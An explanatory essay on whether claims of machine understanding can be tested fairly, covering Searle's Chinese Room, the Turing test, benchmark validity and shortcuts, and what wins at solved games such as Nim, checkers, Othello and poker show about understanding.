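# Can claims of machine understanding be tested fairly? Solved games, shortcuts and the Chinese Room

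## What does strong AI claim, and what must a fair test of it do?

Strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer really understands and has a mind. The evidence people have offered for it includes victories at chess and Go, conversations in which a machine passed for a person, and high marks in exams meant for humans. Whether the machines also understood anything is a further question, and the answer depends partly on what else could have produced the same results.

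The American philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to distinguish it from a more modest claim, weak AI. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state hypotheses precisely and test them. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program is itself a mind and literally understands. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

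His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he leaves in a rage without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a human reader will answer no, although the story never says so. Schank's program could give such answers too, because it held a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. Testing a machine can address only the first conclusion, because the second is about human psychology and would need evidence from people.

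Many people now use "strong AI" in a different sense, to mean AI that is very capable, perhaps as good as a person at most tasks. Under the definitions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, a believer in weak AI can grant that machines act intelligently, and the dispute is over whether such action can be real intelligence. So someone may expect machines to outdo every human expert and still reject strong AI. Schank's program, by contrast, did something quite modest, but its admirers credited it with understanding. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he counted brains as machines, but he denied that running a program is enough by itself. In his argument for this, the Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules.

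### What "understanding" could mean

Searle used clear cases to show what he meant by "understanding". He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese, while his car and his adding machine understood nothing. These cases were enough for his purpose, but a tester needs to be more specific because people use the word for at least three properties.

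One is grasp of meaning, or knowing what words are about. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the difficulty of acquiring it as the symbol-grounding problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the problem with a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every symbol leads to further symbols, and at some point one of them has to connect with something outside language. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "tickle", which people connect with a sensation but a program trained on text can connect only with other words.

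A second property is conscious grasp, the experience of understanding something. Searle came to link meaning closely to consciousness, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that his 1980 argument does not directly support this shift. People who reject the link can hold that a program might understand without being conscious, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language.

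The third is ability that carries over to new cases. Mitchell and Krakauer connect human understanding with concepts that let people generalise, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise and explain themselves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes up Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections" and discusses grokking, in which a model seems for a long time only to memorise its training data, then abruptly begins to handle new data. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates functional understanding of roughly this sort from human-like understanding, and recommends describing what systems can do in functional terms.

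Behaviour can reveal the third property fairly directly, as long as the test cases are new to the system. Whether it can reveal a grasp of meaning depends on one's theory of meaning. If a word's meaning comes from its role among other words and inferences, a long enough run of good answers is evidence that the system grasps it. If meaning requires contact with the world, text alone is not enough to decide, and a tester would also have to know how the system acquired its words. Conscious grasp is the hardest to test, because it can only be inferred from behaviour in the way people infer it in one another.

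Experts may disagree partly because they use "understanding" in these different senses. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", which left each respondent to choose the sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the field as deeply divided in 2026.

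### Turing's test

Thirty years before Searle, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, tried to avoid having to define thinking. He began with the question "Can machines think?" but worried that an answer based on the ordinary use of the words would amount to an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In the version now called the Turing test, the judge has to tell a machine from a person.

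Turing meant this as a question that people could answer by trying it out, not as a definition of thinking. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which he said that he did not want to give a definition and saw no need for anyone to agree on one.

Several of Turing's rules are meant to make the test fair. Typed messages hide the machine's looks and voice, which have nothing to do with thought. The interrogator may ask about almost anything, such as a sonnet, a sum or a chess problem, and may follow up an answer. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". His imagined candidate has to explain why a line of verse compares someone to a summer's day and not to a spring day, which would not scan, or a winter's day, which would not be flattering. Follow-up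 questions like these test the third sense of understanding, because a stock answer to one question will seldom fit the next.

He also conceded that the game might be too hard on the machine. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away with slow, inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in its own way but be bad at imitating people. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* explains, he therefore considered doing well sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

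How strongly passing the Turing test supports the claim that a machine thinks depends on how the test is run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reads Turing as treating a pass as probabilistic support: many long sessions with skilled interrogators should raise confidence a good deal, and one short session with a novice hardly at all. On this reading, a pass can count as evidence even though an unthinking machine could conceivably achieve one. Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* tries to reconcile the philosophers' view that the test is hopeless as a logical guarantee with the feeling that only stubbornness would make anyone dismiss a full pass.

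Turing's approach meets most resistance over consciousness. He considered the objection that no machine equals a brain until it writes sonnets out of emotions it has felt. He answered that, on the strictest version of this standard, nobody could know that any other person thinks either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* summarises Searle's later position that we credit a lifelike robot with a mind only until we can explain its behaviour in some other way. This does not prove that the robot lacks a mind, but it shows that a good rival explanation weakens behavioural evidence for any of the three properties.

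### Benchmarks and construct validity

Researchers now compare language models, which are programs trained to predict text, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is a set of school word problems. The metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one, so the score does not show the reasoning itself.

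Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the property the test is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the concept in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Psychologists needed it for properties such as personality, which no one can check directly, and no one can check understanding directly either. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that scores can justify claims about human-like abilities only within a theory of how those abilities relate to one another. A tester of understanding would therefore have to say first which sense of the word they mean, and what else a system that understands in that sense should be able to do.

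Construct validity suffers when a test contains a shortcut, a way of scoring well without using the ability being tested. For example, if the right option in a multiple-choice reading test is usually the longest, a program that always picks the longest option will do well without reading anything. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that succeed on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, so changing the conditions exposes them. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if a system's statistical correlations were rich enough to match human ability everywhere. For the third sense of understanding it probably would not, but someone who cares about conscious grasp could go on using it.

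### Two errors and their cost

A test of understanding can pass a system that lacks understanding, or fail one that has it. Shortcuts lead to the first error. The second can occur when a strict answer format causes a system to fail even though it solved the problem, or when the test requires something other than understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so loses the Turing test when asked "Are you a machine?" Error rates also depend on who takes the test. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that a test that is reliable for people may not be reliable for language models, which can pick up far more correlations from text than any person could.

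Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the two errors cost. In its odds form it reads:

odds of understanding after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass if the system understands ÷ chance of a pass if it does not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. To use invented figures, suppose a system has a 10% chance of understanding before the test, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90% of systems that understand would pass, and 5% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is then 90 ÷ 5, or 18, so a pass raises the odds to 18 to 9, a probability of about 67%. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would understand, and 90 of these would pass. Of the 900 that do not understand, 45 would also pass, so 90 of the 135 passes would come from systems that understand.

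If 80% of the systems that do not understand can now pass, the ratio drops to 1.125. Those systems produce 720 passes, compared with the same 90 from systems that do understand, so a pass raises the probability of understanding from 10% to only about 11%.

| Invented case, starting from 10% | Pass rate with understanding | Pass rate without | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
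|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test | 90% | 5% | 18 | 67% | 1% |
| Same test, once people build for it | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 11% | 5% |
| Test that is hard on machines | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% | 8% |

The last row illustrates the second error. If most systems that understand would also fail the test, a failure barely changes the probability that the system understands, so a sceptic who cites it has shown little.

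Time and effort are enough to move a test from the first row to the second. When a test is new, no one has designed a system around it. Afterwards builders can study the questions, try many designs and keep whichever score best, and if the test contains a shortcut, somebody is likely to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people on all sides conceded that entrants in the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing-test contest, built their programs solely to win. A language model can gain a similar advantage without anyone intending it, because the questions and answers may end up in its training data, a problem known as contamination. If the pass rate among systems that do not understand climbs from 5% to 20% and then to 80%, the probability that a system that passes does understand falls from 67% to 33% to 11%, even though the test and the score stay the same. Preparation need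 not lower this probability, because some builders may find that the easiest way to pass is to give the system the ability itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that repeating the test in many long sessions with different experts can make a lucky pass as unlikely as we like. But a system that relies on a shortcut will pass every session in which the shortcut works, so a different kind of test is more useful than another run of the same one.

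No test result will persuade everyone. A reader convinced by the Chinese Room gives zero odds to the idea that a program by itself produces understanding, and zero odds stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. A behaviourist, who holds that acting intelligently is all there is to intelligence, thinks that no system could pass a complete test of behaviour and lack intelligence. These two could agree about every score and still disagree about strong AI. Test results matter to people between these positions, who most need an estimate of how often systems without understanding pass. There is no agreed list of such systems to count, but a tester can build a system that nearly everyone agrees understands nothing, such as a bare list of instructions, and see whether it passes.

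## What does winning a game show when a perfect strategy exists?

A player can win some games just by following a list of instructions. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. A short rule wins every game of Nim that can be won. A machine that follows it will beat almost anyone who has not learnt it, but few people would conclude that the machine understands anything.

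Someone who generalises from Nim might argue as follows:

1. The game has an optimal strategy, which is a rule for choosing moves that secures the best result obtainable against perfect opposition.
2. A machine can carry out this strategy mechanically, without understanding the game.
3. So a machine's win at the game shows engineering, not intelligence.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because there does not seem to be a standard one. The closest published version is *Chess is Too Easy* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), by the American AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and some people took this as support for strong AI. Bringsjord replied that a "mindless system" could in theory play invincible chess by following every possible line of play to a mate or a draw. He defined strong AI as the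 view that all human thought is algorithmic, from which its supporters infer that engineers will one day build a self-conscious robot. He was therefore mainly concerned with conscious grasp.

Other critics of Deep Blue reached a similar conclusion without appealing to perfect play. In The Spokesman-Review, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not, while Searle called the machine "a hunk of junk that somebody's designed". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) objected to the rush to dismiss the result and was willing to call Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent.

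Even if a machine could win a game mechanically, a particular winner may not have done so. The argument therefore needs a further premise, either that this machine had the optimal strategy and used it, or that machines without understanding win about as often as machines with it. In the second case, the likelihood ratio of a win is close to 1, so the win is hardly evidence of understanding. Whether either premise is true varies greatly from game to game.

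### Zermelo's theorem and backward induction

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published what is generally regarded as the first formal theorem about games, with chess as his example. The modern version covers games in which two players with opposite interests take turns, both can see the whole position, and chance plays no part. If such a game has finitely many positions and must end, the first player can force a win, or the second player can, or both can force at least a draw.

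The usual proof today is by backward induction, which starts from the end of the game:

1. Label every finished position with its result.
2. Find the positions from which every legal move leads to a labelled position, and give each one the best label that the player to move can reach.
3. Repeat until the opening position has a label.
4. To play perfectly, always choose a move that keeps the best label available.

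Small games of Nim show how the procedure works. When no objects are left, the player to move has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last one. A single heap is a win for the player to move, who takes all of it. Two heaps of one are a loss, because the only move leaves the opponent a single heap. Heaps of one and two are a win, because taking one object from the larger heap leaves the opponent two heaps of one. The same reasoning extends to heaps of any size. It also works for chess, as long as the rules about repeated positions stop a game from going on for ever.

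Zermelo did not use this method. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated his paper into English and found that most modern accounts of it are partly wrong. Zermelo mainly wanted to know how long a player with a winning position needs to win, and he claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. He argued that a longer win would repeat a position, and that the winner could have skipped the moves in between by playing the first time as they did the second. The mathematician Dénes Kőnig noticed a gap in this proof, because the opponent might also play differently. László Kalmár later proved the claim anyway, even for games with infinitely many positions.

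Zermelo wanted to know whether one could define the value of a position mathematically, without referring to an imaginary perfect player. He wrote that his analysis did not deal with methods of practical play. He left open whether the starting position in chess is a win for either side, and remarked that with an exact answer "chess would of course lose the character of a game at all".

Nobody has found that answer, because the search is too long. Bringsjord gave the arithmetic in the same MIT Technology Review article. With about 32 options per turn, a move by each side produces roughly a thousand continuations, and a 40-move game produces about 10^120. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second and would still have needed about 10^104 years to search them all. Zermelo's theorem therefore supports the premise that chess has an optimal strategy, but not the claim that any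 machine can carry it out.

### Nim, where the argument works

Nim has a formula that makes the search unnecessary. The American mathematician Charles Bouton published it in 1901. Suppose that the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 objects. Write each number in binary, so that the columns stand for fours, twos and ones, and put a 1 under every column that contains an odd number of 1s:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
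|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is 2 in binary. The rule is to leave the opponent a sum of zero. Only the twos column has an odd number of 1s, and only the heap of three has a 1 in that column. Changing that 1 to a 0 turns three into one, so the winning move is to take two objects from the heap of three. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, with a sum of zero. If the opponent then removes the whole heap of five, the machine should take three from the heap of four. That leaves two heaps of one, so the opponent has to take one and the machine takes the last.

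The rule works because any move from a sum of zero changes exactly one heap, so at least one column becomes odd and the sum is no longer zero. From any other sum, a player can restore zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost digit changed goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. An empty table also has a sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last object.

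Visitors to the New York World's Fair in 1940 could play Nim against the Nimatron, an electrical relay machine from Westinghouse. The British firm Ferranti showed its Nimrod computer, which also played Nim, at the Festival of Britain in 1951. These machines could lose only to a human who had a winning position and made no mistakes, since no strategy can save a lost position against perfect play.

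The argument is sound for Nim. A machine without understanding will win every winnable game, and one with understanding could do no better, so a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of at most 1. Changing the rules slightly, so that whoever takes the last object loses, gives a more informative test. A machine with only the old rule will keep restoring zero and lose games it could have won. Someone who knows why the rule works can adapt it by playing as before until a move would leave no heap larger than one, then leaving an odd number of those heaps. This tests the third sense of understanding, ability that carries over to new cases, which the original game did not test.

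### Hex, where nobody has the strategy

Proving that a perfect strategy exists is sometimes much easier than finding it. Researchers therefore distinguish several levels of solving a game, as *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) explains. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result under perfect play but need not provide a strategy. A weak solution also provides a strategy from the starting position. A strong solution covers every position that can arise, including after mistakes by either side. Bouton's formula is a strong solution to Nim.

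Hex is the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join a different pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. A full board always contains a chain for exactly one player, so a draw is impossible and one player must have a winning strategy.

A strategy-stealing proof used by the mathematician John Nash shows that the first player has a winning strategy in Hex. If the second player had one, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if they had moved second. If the strategy called for the cell that already held the extra stone, they would place another stone anywhere. An extra stone never does any harm in Hex, so the first player would win too. The players cannot both win, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. The proof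 does not identify any good moves.

Computers have found winning strategies for Hex on boards of up to 9 by 9 cells, but nobody knows one for large boards. Backward induction would find one in principle, so a mechanical procedure does exist. Even so, if a program beat an expert on a large board today, nobody could explain the win by saying that the program had carried out the optimal strategy.

### Checkers

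Checkers, or English draughts, is the best-known case in which a computer found a perfect strategy for a game that people play seriously. In 1963 a program by the AI pioneer Arthur Samuel won one game against a capable player, and people exaggerated the result until some claimed that checkers was solved. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced an actual weak solution in 2007, showing that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

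Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the team worked from both ends of the game. From the end, they used retrograde analysis, a form of backward induction over a complete list of positions. The program first labelled every position with one piece on the board as a win. It then took each two-piece position and followed the moves until they reached a one-piece position with a known value or repeated, which is a draw. It continued in this way up to ten pieces. The finished database gave the correct result for about 3.9 × 10^13 positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so play soon reaches a position in the database.

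The team searched forwards from the start of the game. One program kept a tree of the positions that still mattered to the proof and chose which to examine next. Two others used different methods to try to settle each chosen position. Most positions never had to be examined, because proving that a player can hold a draw requires only one good reply to each possible move by the opponent.

In the opening, for example, Black moves first and has seven possible moves. For one of them, the team examined all seven replies by White and found that none does better than a draw, so Black is guaranteed at least a draw. For each of the other six, they only had to find one reply that stops Black from winning. The whole proof used only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

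The forward search took about 10^14 calculations, or one for every five million positions in the game. The project began in 1989 and at its peak in 1992 used more than 200 processors at once. The team checked their results for errors and argued that a mistake deep in the tree would be very unlikely to change the result at the top. The stored part of the proof contains about ten million positions. When a player goes beyond it, the program works out the rest as needed, taking about two minutes per search.

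Checkers has met the argument's conditions only since 2007. Schaeffer's team had earlier built Chinook, a program that narrowly lost the 1992 world championship match to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley withdrew from their 1994 rematch because of illness. By 1996 Chinook was stronger than any human player. It used databases for the final phase of the game, but before that phase it relied on a limited search and estimates of how good a position was. Chinook therefore could not have achieved these results by executing a perfect strategy, because nobody yet had one for the whole game.

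Perfect play at checkers guarantees only a draw. A machine can win only if its opponent makes a mistake, and the stored proof does not always show how to exploit one. A strategy could therefore count as optimal and still let a weak player draw. For this reason, *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* describes a further level, ultra-strong solving, which aims to improve the chances of beating the theoretical result against a fallible opponent.

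### Has anyone solved Othello?

Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs on an 8 by 8 board, may also have been solved. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) claimed a weak solution, with perfect play again ending in a draw. The game has about 10^28 possible positions, some 20 million times as many as checkers.

The method resembles the checkers proof, and *2023 ACG Solution Methods* (2023), a talk by Martin Müller of the checkers team, groups the two together. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 distinct positions that can occur with 50 squares still empty and used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 of them whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw. To prove these predictions, he used a modified version of Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, on a supercomputer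 belonging to his employer, Preferred Networks. In total, the program searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions.

Takizawa described the result as barely a weak solution, because some positions still take a lot of computing to play. The program never loses from the starting position, but it may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), his later paper, proposed a level between weak and strong solving and reached it for Othello on a 6 by 6 board, but not for the full game.

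Independent checking has been limited. A March 2024 explainer in the magazine of Japan's Information Processing Society, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), warned that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed or replicated. In *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a discussion on a computer-chess forum, one participant worried that the changes to Edax might cause the search to overlook moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it. He explained that the change affected the search's speed and not its correctness, and he was fairly sure that the part of Edax that solves positions was reliable. Nobody seems to have published a full independent rerun of the calculation, though the code and data are public, so Othello is best described as probably solved until somebody does.

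### Poker, where the perfect strategy bluffs

Zermelo's theorem does not apply to poker because players hide their cards. Two-player poker still has an optimal strategy, but it requires choosing some moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the optimal strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability. No opponent can beat this on average, but it also does not exploit a player who always chooses rock.

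In 2015 Michael Bowling and three colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Their program played a huge number of rounds against itself. At every decision it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each alternative would have done, and it then chose actions with higher regret more often. The resulting strategy is not exactly optimal, but even a perfect opponent would gain less than a thousandth of the larger forced bet per game. The researchers estimated that someone could play against it for a lifetime without distinguishing it from a perfect strategy.

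This near-optimal strategy bluffs, although nobody programmed it with a theory of deception. A small game shows why bluffing can be optimal. Suppose the pot holds 1 coin, and Ann is equally likely to have a hand that beats Bob's or one that loses to it. Only Ann knows which. She may bet 1 coin, and Bob may then call or fold.

If Ann bets only when she has the winning hand, Bob will learn to fold every time, and she will win an average of half a coin per round. If she also bets with half of her losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff. When Bob calls, he gains 2 coins in one case out of three and loses 1 coin in the other two, so he breaks even and cannot improve by always calling or always folding. Ann's average rises to three-quarters of a coin. Her best strategy is therefore to bluff at a set frequency, which a machine can do with a table and a source of random numbers.

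Bringsjord argued that deception is "an incredibly complex concept". To mislead someone, he wrote, a computer must understand that an idea is false and how it connects with the person's other beliefs. He may be right about conversation, which he had in mind, but a poker program can bluff, which looks like deception, without any model of what its opponent believes. Someone who saw only the bluffs could easily overestimate how much the program understood.

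### Where the argument holds and where it stops

A perfect strategy can exist without anyone having found it, and a known one could take too much time or memory to run. The argument works only if the machine has a perfect strategy and can carry it out.

| Game | Approximate number of positions | Result under perfect play | Does a machine have an optimal strategy it can afford to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
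| Nim, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 | 120 | First player wins | Yes |
| Two-player limit hold'em | 3 × 10^17 | Dealer has a small advantage | Very nearly |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Draw | Yes, since 2007 |
| Othello | 10^28 | Draw, if the 2023 claim is correct | Probably |
| Hex, large boards | Grows rapidly with the board | First player wins | No |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | Unknown | No |
| Go, 19 by 19 | 10^170 | Unknown | No |

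The number of positions alone does not determine what a win shows. Nim with heaps of a million objects would have an enormous number of positions, but a machine could still play it perfectly by using the formula instead of searching. No such formula is known for chess or Go. Chess programs can play perfectly once only a few pieces remain, by looking the position up in a table, but those tables don't cover most of the game. Kasparov has said that chess is too complex for anyone ever to solve. Takizawa thinks it might be the next great game to be solved, though perhaps only after theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

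For chess and Go, then, the argument fails at the claim that a machine can carry out the optimal strategy. A program that beats a champion must be doing something else, and we cannot infer what from the existence of a perfect strategy. Bringsjord recognised this and added a second argument. He wrote that a computer that looks very far ahead, though not to the end of the game, can beat the best human players if it also has "a pinch of knowledge" about chess. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how Deep Blue worked, and it would need the same support if chess had no perfect strategy.

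The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997). He argued that the number of lines of play grows so quickly that no conceivable machine can play good chess by searching mindlessly through them. It has to ignore nearly all of them and concentrate on the few that look promising. To do this it needs heuristics, rules of thumb drawn from experience of the game, and he took Deep Blue's use of them as a sign of some real intelligence.

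Van Gelder is right that exhaustive search cannot explain good chess, but a selective search can still be mindless. A machine can follow a rule such as "look first at moves that leave the opponent few replies" as mechanically as it follows the rule for Nim, so the need for heuristics does not show that the machine understands them. Each argument relies too heavily on the size of the game. What a victory at chess or Go is evidence of depends on how the program chooses its moves.

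The same reasoning applies to people. A child who has memorised the rule for Nim can beat a professor, but this doesn't prove mathematical insight. Chess is different because no person can search billions of positions in their head, as a computer can. A win at chess can therefore be good evidence of understanding in a person and much weaker evidence in a computer. This is not a double standard as long as the judgement is based on what each could have done without understanding, not on what each is made of.

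### Whose intelligence found the strategy?

A defender of machine intelligence may reply that finding a perfect strategy takes understanding, even if following one doesn't. This is plausible for Nim, but it was Bouton who found the strategy, and the Nimatron's designers knew how to win before they built the machine. Searle similarly describes Deep Blue as something "that somebody's designed", which suggests that any intelligence a machine displays may belong to its designers.

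Credit is harder to divide in checkers. Schaeffer's team designed the databases and search programs, and started the search from a line of play that human experts considered best. Grandmasters had suspected for decades that the game was a draw. But the machine produced knowledge that its makers did not have, since no person worked out the trillions of values in the database or the replies in the proof. When the team compared the main lines with published human analysis, they found no errors in the computer's results and some unimportant ones in the human analysis.

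A sceptic can answer that a machine can produce knowledge without understanding it, as a telescope does when it shows astronomers something new. Retrograde analysis is a fixed procedure, and if a machine can follow a strategy without understanding, it can presumably follow a procedure for finding strategies without understanding too. This answer is convincing for the endgame database, which the program built by repeating the same simple operation trillions of times. It is somewhat less convincing for the forward search, which had to select the positions worth examining. However, people wrote the methods for selecting them, and the team described its approach as needing little knowledge of the game.

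Bringsjord traced this kind of scepticism to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who held that computing machines originate nothing and only do what we order them to do. The poker program's designers ordered it to reduce its regrets, and it worked out how often to bluff in trillions of situations, which none of them had done. Game theorists already knew that good poker involves bluffing, but the particular strategy was new. If "doing what we order" includes results like this, a machine could fit Lovelace's description and still discover a great deal.

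A machine would give stronger evidence of understanding if it received only the rules of Nim, discovered the binary formula for itself, and could explain why the formula works and adapt it when the rules changed. Even then, a tester would have to check how much of the method its builders had supplied and whether the formula was in its training data, as it would be for any language model trained on text about the game.

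## Does the Chinese Room show that no test of behaviour is enough?

A machine that worked out the formula for Nim by itself, explained it and adapted it to new rules would have passed a demanding test. Searle used the Chinese Room to argue that even such a machine might understand nothing, and that a harder test would not settle the question. He was responding to Schank's program for answering questions about stories, but he thought the argument applied to any program.

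Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and is not sure he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first, and a third, with rules for handing certain symbols back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, Schank's term for a description like the one his program had of restaurants. They call the second batch a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers.

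The same people also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. After some practice, his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, and so are his English ones. Nobody reading the answers could tell that he understands only English. Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks when he answers the Chinese questions.

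Searle added that a person could follow whatever formal rules a programmer writes and still not understand. This goes further than saying that two systems can give the same answers by different methods. If he is right, a tester cannot establish understanding from good answers, or by reading the program that produced them.

### From form to meaning

In later work Searle set out the reasoning in numbered steps. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes them in full, and in slightly plainer words they are:

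1. Programs are purely formal. They handle symbols by shape, which Searle calls syntax.
2. Form is not the same as meaning, or semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
3. Minds have contents, so that a thought is about something.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to have a mind.

A computer will answer "4" if someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", but in Searle's view it has no idea that "4" means four, or that it means anything. He was therefore writing about grasp of meaning, the first of the three senses of understanding.

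Most of the dispute is over the second step. A supporter of strong AI thinks that the right formal process, if rich enough, does produce meaning, and the room is meant to change that person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter version of the argument: if strong AI is true, there is a program that would give an understanding of Chinese to any system that ran it. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese, so strong AI is false.

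Searle also compared understanding with the weather. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison works only if understanding is like rain in this respect. A computer that simulates adding two numbers arrives at the real sum. Dennett pointed out in a 1982 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books that a program connected to an oil refinery really controls the refinery. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like getting wet or like running a refinery.

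### The paper machine and the chess room

Turing had already imagined a person doing a computer's work without knowing what it was for, and this did not make him doubt that machines could think. In 1948, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described writing a chess program for a "paper machine", a set of simple instructions in ordinary language for a person to carry out. The person would not need to know how to play chess, or even that "N–QB7" is a move. During the war, Turing had written similar instructions for clerks, then called computers, who helped to break German codes without knowing what their calculations were for.

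Searle used the same arrangement to argue the opposite. In a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, he objected to the claims people made for Deep Blue. He imagined a man who does not know chess and is given symbols. The symbols describe positions on a board, but the man doesn't know that. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes symbols back. If the book is good enough he wins, and people outside say that he understands chess. They are wrong, and Searle thought it would be just as wrong to say that Deep Blue understands chess. In his view Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers and programmers.

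Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that he had cited Deep Blue only to contrast human and machine approaches to chess. Searle answered by quoting a passage from Kurzweil's book suggesting that Deep Blue had been thinking through each move, while Kasparov had lacked the time to think.

In the review, Searle called chess "in principle a solvable game", but the chess room does not depend on this. Its only premise about the program is that a person could carry it out without understanding. So, unlike the argument from perfect strategies, it would apply equally to Nim and to chess, and to a program that played badly.

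Chess is a slightly awkward example for Searle, though. The man with the Chinese symbols does not know that one of them stands for hamburgers, which exist outside the room. A bishop is little more than the moves the rules allow it, so a system that handles the symbol for a bishop correctly in every position has much less left to learn than the man does. Searle answered that the computer's symbols could equally stand for baseball plays or dance steps. That would require a dance with the same structure as chess, which seems unlikely. His stronger point is that Kasparov was consciously looking at a board and planning, and that nothing like this happened inside Deep Blue. But it is less obvious that knowing what a bishop is requires consciousness.

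### Does the whole system understand?

The most common answer to Searle is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and his notes, and it may understand Chinese even though he does not.

Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know what the symbols meant. Searle also thought the systems reply implied that far too many things understand. If the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough, a stomach might understand, since it also processes information at some level of description.

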